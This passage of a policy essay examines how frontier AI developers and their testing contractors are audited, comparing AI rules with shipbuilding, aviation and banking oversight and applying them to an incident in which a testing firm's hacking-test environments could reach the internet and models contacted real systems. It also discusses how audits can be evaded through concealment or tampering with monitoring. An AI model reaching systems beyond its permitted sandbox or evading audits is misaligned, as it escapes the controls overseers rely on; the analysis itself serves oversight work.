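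Registration may not cover the firms that test models for dangerous abilities. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, an accountant who checks whether a developer followed its framework would have to register, but a security firm that tests whether a model can break into a network might not, although its mistakes could do more harm.

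The AI Act has the strictest rule on auditors' own contractors, but the rule applies to different audits. Article 33 covers notified bodies, private organisations that assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools. A notified body that gives work to a subcontractor or subsidiary must make sure the other firm meets the same requirements, inform the national authority and take full responsibility for the work. These duties closely resemble the rules for firms that measure the thickness of ships' hulls. The developer must also agree to the subcontractor or subsidiary, which protects the developer's secrets but lets it influence who inspects its system.

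Article 33 doesn't cover evaluators of general-purpose models, so a testing firm could pass part of its work on a frontier model to another company without meeting the article's conditions, unless its contract with the developer prevented it. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so there will be little early evidence of how well Article 33 works.

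### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the newest instrument, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Each signatory of the White House's 4-point AI accord promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The monitoring is supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A strict reading would cover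 a signatory's models even on a testing firm's machines. The extracts don't mention contractors or affiliates. Microsoft and Amazon, which host and sell other companies' models, did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what to show that auditor. A signatory also couldn't rely on the accord in place of an Illinois audit. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute only if it requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and the accord requires nothing.

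The signatories acknowledged that turning their promises into law may later make sense. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was announced on 4 October 2026 and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

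## Which rules from older industries would work for AI development?

Five rules from shipbuilding, aviation, nuclear power and banking seem worth considering for AI development: a list of safety-critical activities, approved suppliers, audit rights that extend to every tier of subcontractor, direct legal authority over suppliers, and auditors that the developer doesn't choose. They would need some adaptation. An inspector can visit the yard where a submarine is being built and find the hull much the same a month later, but AI developers may change their models every week, and their contractors can work from anywhere with an internet connection. How well each rule would work depends partly on what auditors could examine inside an AI company.

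### Auditing a whole AI company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Independent experts with access to confidential information would check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with the law, industry standards and its own policies. Several authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if developers adopted the plan.

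The audit would cover the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A developer may protect its public model well but run a riskier one internally, or it may loosen a filter the week after the test. It may also secure its public service but leave thieves a way into the computers that store its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

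Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment begins soon.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; auditors query versions of one system and see a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
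| AAL-2 | Months; auditors partly see how key models work, interview staff and read internal records | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties, tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
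| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle for a large company, since a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million. But an AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company tells its auditors, so it would offer little protection against a developer or contractor that hid a failed test.

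Few organisations have experts in all of cybersecurity, biology and company governance, so the plan lets a lead auditor hire specialists. The lead coordinates the audit and takes responsibility for all of it. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor that did all the work, and suggest that requiring the lead to sign the findings might help. A signature makes someone accountable, but certified mechanics also signed for repairs by uncertified shops, so an audit report should state who did each part of the work.

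The plan barely covers the developer's own contractors. Its "flow-down" agreements bind the specialists the lead auditor hires, and no rule gives auditors rights over the developer's suppliers or sister companies. The nearest provisions let auditors ask outside parties about their dealings with the developer, and give the lead auditor the results of security tests that the developer commissioned separately. At AAL-3, auditors could examine any system, process or decision in the company. They could presumably read its contract with a testing firm, but they couldn't make that firm give them access to its machines.

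### The industry's case for flexibility

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a looser approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Its members engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer decides when and how thoroughly it is assessed.

The Frontier Model Forum points to practical obstacles to outside assessment. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and may reveal trade secrets. Models also vary in their answers, so a test may give a different result even when it is repeated properly. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while one close to a threshold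 may need new tests designed by the assessor.

This is a good argument for letting assessors choose their methods, but a weaker one for letting developers choose whether an assessment takes place, because a developer may be wrong about how close its model is to a threshold. Classification societies separate these decisions. A shipyard can't exempt its own hull from a survey, but the surveyor has some freedom over which welds to examine.

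The Forum also uses the term "third-party assessment" for some work that isn't an independent audit. An outside firm may confirm a developer's results, test the model by its own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A firm that supplies missing staff is doing part of the developer's safety-critical work, so someone else needs to check that work. Irregular, which built and ran hacking tests for four developers, seems to have done at least some work of this kind.

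### A list of safety-critical activities

A regulator could publish a list of activities that need special care, whoever does them. The list might include testing for dangerous capabilities, using a model with its safeguards switched off, storing model weights, and building the training environments that teach a model to follow safety rules. A developer would have to report which company did each activity, on which systems, and with which version of the model. Airlines already give the FAA a similar list of their maintenance providers every month.

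Of the five rules, this one is best suited to work with no fixed site. It would cover a hacking test in the developer's own building, on a testing firm's machines or on rented cloud servers. It would also cover a sister company that trained the model, even without a contract between the two firms. An airline gives the FAA a street address for each provider, but an address would be of little use for a test on rented machines that exist for three days. An AI developer would instead need to identify the cloud account and say who controlled it.

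It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. If it covered only "dangerous-capability tests", a developer could avoid listing one by calling it a product trial. If it covered all data labelling, regulators would receive reports on thousands of people correcting grammar. Like the FAA's rule for airlines, the list could combine a general test of danger with fixed categories that an inspector can check. One category could be any outside access to a model with reduced safeguards. The developer has to grant that access, so its computer records should show who had it.

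Regulators would also need to update the list. A list written in 2022 might have left out training environments, which have since become an important part of what developers buy. A yearly review, like the one California already requires for the definitions in its AI law, would help, but a new kind of work could still go unlisted for months.

### Approved suppliers

Under an approved-supplier rule, a developer could give designated activities only to firms that an outside body had approved. Brundage and colleagues propose such a scheme for auditors, with several levels of certificate and separate endorsements for subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit. A non-profit body under government oversight, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw approval. The same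 approach could apply to firms that run safety tests for developers. California's new register of auditors may not cover these firms.

In shipbuilding, a classification society approves the steel mill, the welding procedure and the welder separately. AI testing could work the same way, with separate approvals for the testing firm, the design of its simulated network, and the engineers who set up the network. A firm could then keep its own approval while it waited for approval of a new kind of network.

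The shortage of evaluators is a serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations probably have only a few hundred full-time staff who evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They put METR at about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at about 15 to 20. Strict approval of evaluators could reduce this supply further, at least at first, and leave developers waiting, as builders in England have waited for decisions on tall buildings.

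The number of auditors needed depends on what they are asked to approve. If 300 evaluators each spent half their time on audits, they could do 150 person-years of work a year. If auditing one model took ten people six months, or five person-years, they could complete 30 audits a year. Ten developers that each released six important models a year would need 60. But the same evaluators could audit each of the ten companies once a year and spend 15 person-years on each. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a shortage of evaluators is a reason to audit companies and their suppliers regularly instead of auditing every model.

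Frequent changes to models are another reason to approve a supplier's methods, because that approval would remain useful after a model changes, while approval of a single version might not. If a developer changes its system every week, a three-month audit will describe a system that has since changed about 13 times. Developers have also updated models in the middle of evaluators' tests, or substituted weaker ones without notice when demand was high.

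For the parts that change quickly, Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happened, and use software to monitor settings continuously. A certificate would state the conditions it depended on and lapse when one of them changed materially. The SUBSAFE programme similarly requires anyone who opens up a certified part of a submarine to show that they have restored it. But submarine engineers know which parts matter for watertightness, while AI auditors have not agreed how large a change in a model should trigger a new review.

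### Audit rights at every tier

A developer's contracts for designated work could require each supplier to admit the developer's auditor, keep certain records, and include the same requirements in its own contracts. EU banking law already requires audit terms in banks' contracts with technology suppliers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to banks. Similar terms for AI developers would extend what these companies already do, but a small data-labelling firm might find them harder to meet.

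Trade secrets are a problem for both developers and testing firms. A testing firm may hold unreleased models from several rivals, so an auditor working for one developer could see another's secrets. A developer may also want to keep its model from the testing firm, and the testing firm may want to keep its questions from the developer, because the developer could train the model on the answers.

Companies considering a merger manage a similar risk with "clean rooms", isolated places where a few people who take no part in commercial decisions can read confidential documents. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried protected computing hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its own material secret, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In the meantime, a contract could limit the auditor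 to records of the developer's own tests and the settings of any machines that several customers shared.

Records matter more than entry here. An auditor who visits a testing firm in June can't inspect a simulated network that the firm deleted in March. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes three contract terms that would make past tests easier to trace:

- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every test run. It shows the version of the test environment, the network access in effect, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the machines, and where the evidence is.
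- The evaluator tells a client about any serious fault in an environment that the client's tests used, even if the fault came to light during another client's test.
- Once such a fault is known, the client can require the evaluator to check all the client's past runs against the faulty settings and report which ones they affected.

Ordinary contracts often require notice only if something goes wrong in the client's own project, so a client may never hear about a fault in machines it shared. The commentary's trigger for notice is fairly narrow, because it covers only material faults in systems that the client's runs used. The right to have past runs traced would also push evaluators to keep good records from the start. Otherwise, by the time a client asked, the evaluator might have deleted the logs or never recorded which tests used which settings. SC Media suggests that smaller clients would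 benefit most, because leading AI developers can usually get answers from their evaluators anyway.

The supplier writes these records, which is the same weakness Bradken's steel tests had. An evaluator may record its machines as isolated because it wrongly believes they are. The record should therefore include the result and time of an attempt to reach an outside website from each environment. A client could then ask for the result before the test began, and an auditor could later repeat the attempt on a sample of environments.

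### Direct legal reach over suppliers

A legislature could let a regulator inspect any firm that does designated work for a frontier AI developer, and require the firm to report serious faults itself. American law already treats firms that process bank payments this way, although their work is digital and they may never deal with the public. None of the three state laws on frontier AI puts such a duty on a testing firm.

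The duty to report could be useful even if the regulator had few inspectors. A testing firm that discovered a fault would have two days to tell the regulator, as suppliers of basic reactor components do, and the regulator could then warn every developer that used the firm. A statute could also override any promise to keep customers' names secret, so that a firm couldn't give the promise as a reason to stay silent.

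Inspection is harder across national borders. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and data-labelling firms employ people in many countries, so an American inspector would have no automatic right to enter their workplaces. Aviation has a partial solution. A repair station may not return a part to service if an uncertified shop that worked on it refuses an FAA inspection. A similar rule for AI would bar a developer from using a foreign firm's test to justify releasing a model unless the firm had agreed to inspection. This would give developers a reason to choose firms that agreed.

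A regulator would also need people who understood what they were inspecting. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep such experts, and that dividing the work would prevent any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. But Britain has built a large team. They report that its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which makes it considerably larger than METR or Apollo Research. They describe its American counterpart as having far fewer resources, so the argument about expertise is stronger in the United States than in Britain.

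Direct regulation could also drive away suppliers, a complaint American nuclear operators have long made about their own rules. A data company that earns 2 percent of its income from safety work might drop that work. Limiting the law to designated activities would affect fewer firms, but some of those still covered might leave.

### Assigned auditors and embedded evaluators

Under the last of the five rules, a public body would assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from a common fund. A similar system in Gujarat, which also included repeat measurements, made pollution reports far more truthful. Brundage and colleagues cite that experiment as one of the few tests of alternatives to having the audited company pay. They mention other possible sources of money, including insurers, regulators and an industry levy. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026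 but didn't recommend a particular one.

Brundage and colleagues would limit developers' ability to shop for a lenient auditor. Audit contracts would follow standard terms, and auditors would disclose their financial ties. People who moved between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on an audit. Lead auditors could not own shares directly in the company they audited, and an audit firm should not depend on one client for a material share of its income. Other industries often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent, but Brundage and colleagues suspect it may need to be higher for AI because there are so few possible clients.

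Developers have come closest to accepting outsiders on lasting terms through a voluntary promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

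METR followed in October. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a 15 October Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, their access falls short of what AAL-3 requires.

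Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA adds that Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after its current review.

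UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is apt for daily access, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away. The article also reports that OpenAI has promised an approach similar to Anthropic's, but it names no evaluator already working there.

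Banks also have more examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would struggle just to read everything its staff produce. Krell's company sells security services, but his concern is reasonable. Six people could examine only a small part of Anthropic's work, so it matters a great deal whether METR or Anthropic chooses which part.

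Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, an open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes a condition that evaluators hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it, which Accenture's arrangement would not meet.

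A limit on income from one client would not solve this conflict of interest. Anthropic's fees could be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, but the managers of the joint business would still have a reason to avoid a damaging report. Other work for an audited company can bring in as much as the audit. Before Enron collapsed, it paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Banning auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit would address the conflict more directly, but it would also exclude some of the few firms with enough qualified staff.

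Full random assignment would be difficult while so few evaluators exist. If only three firms can test for biological risks and one of them helped train the model, only two are left to draw from. As a more practical first step, a public body could approve each developer's choice of evaluator, set a minimum term, and require the developer to get its consent before ending the contract. METR and Accenture could keep the access they have, but Anthropic could no longer remove them for an unwelcome finding.

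Embedded evaluators may also miss contracted work, because the access CNA describes covers Anthropic's own systems and staff. An evaluator could read Anthropic's copy of a supplier's test record, but would need an audit clause or the supplier's permission to inspect the machines that ran the test.

### The five rules and the Irregular case

Irregular's machines could reach the internet, although the developers had told their models that they could not. Neither Irregular nor the developers noticed for months. The rules would have affected that fault in quite different ways.

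| Rule | Probable effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of safety-critical activities | Prevented it, if the list came with a check of the connection before each test | The check would have found the open connection before a model could use it |
| Approved suppliers | Neither prevented it nor revealed it sooner | Irregular had the skills and the customers to win approval |
| Audit rights at every tier | Revealed it sooner, if someone had used them | Test records showed models contacting real systems |
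| Direct legal reach | Revealed it sooner to the regulator and other developers | Irregular would have had to report the fault once it knew |
| Assigned auditors | Neither | The fault was apparently a mistake, and an assigned evaluator could have made it too |

A regulator with just a list would have learned only that Irregular was running hacking tests. Prevention comes from the check, a routing rule like England's hold points for tall buildings. Someone who had not built the test environment would try to reach an outside website from it, compare the result with the written agreement, and stop the test if the two differed. The comparison is necessary because some of Irregular's tests were meant to have internet access.

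Such a check takes little time compared with the tests themselves, because a script can try to open a website in seconds. But the engineers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the environment, and listing which tests are allowed to use the internet would take longer than the check.

Approval could have been more effective if it had covered each test environment as well as the firm. An inspector checking the environment could have found the open connection. But if Irregular had opened the connection after the inspection, the approval would have been out of date, so the environment would still have needed a check before each test.

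Flow-down clauses would have added little, because the developers hired Irregular directly. Anthropic already had enough records to find its incidents once it looked. The right to have past runs traced might have helped more. If Irregular could have listed every Anthropic run that used the faulty settings, the January intrusion that Anthropic's first search missed might have appeared on the list in July.

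The duty to notify clients would have made less difference, since Irregular says it told all the affected developers within days of hearing from Anthropic. A duty to report to a regulator within two days would have saved more time, because the regulator would have known about the fault by 29 July, 51 days before Google's incidents became public. It could then have warned other developers and asked Irregular for a full list of customers. The duty would not have helped before July, because Irregular had not yet noticed the fault.

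Assigning a different evaluator might have avoided this error by chance, but it would not have made such errors less likely. Choosing auditors independently helps when they have a reason to be lenient, but nobody has shown that Irregular gained anything from the open connection. If a second team had repeated a sample of Irregular's tests on the same machines, as in Gujarat, it might have noticed the connection, regardless of who had chosen Irregular.
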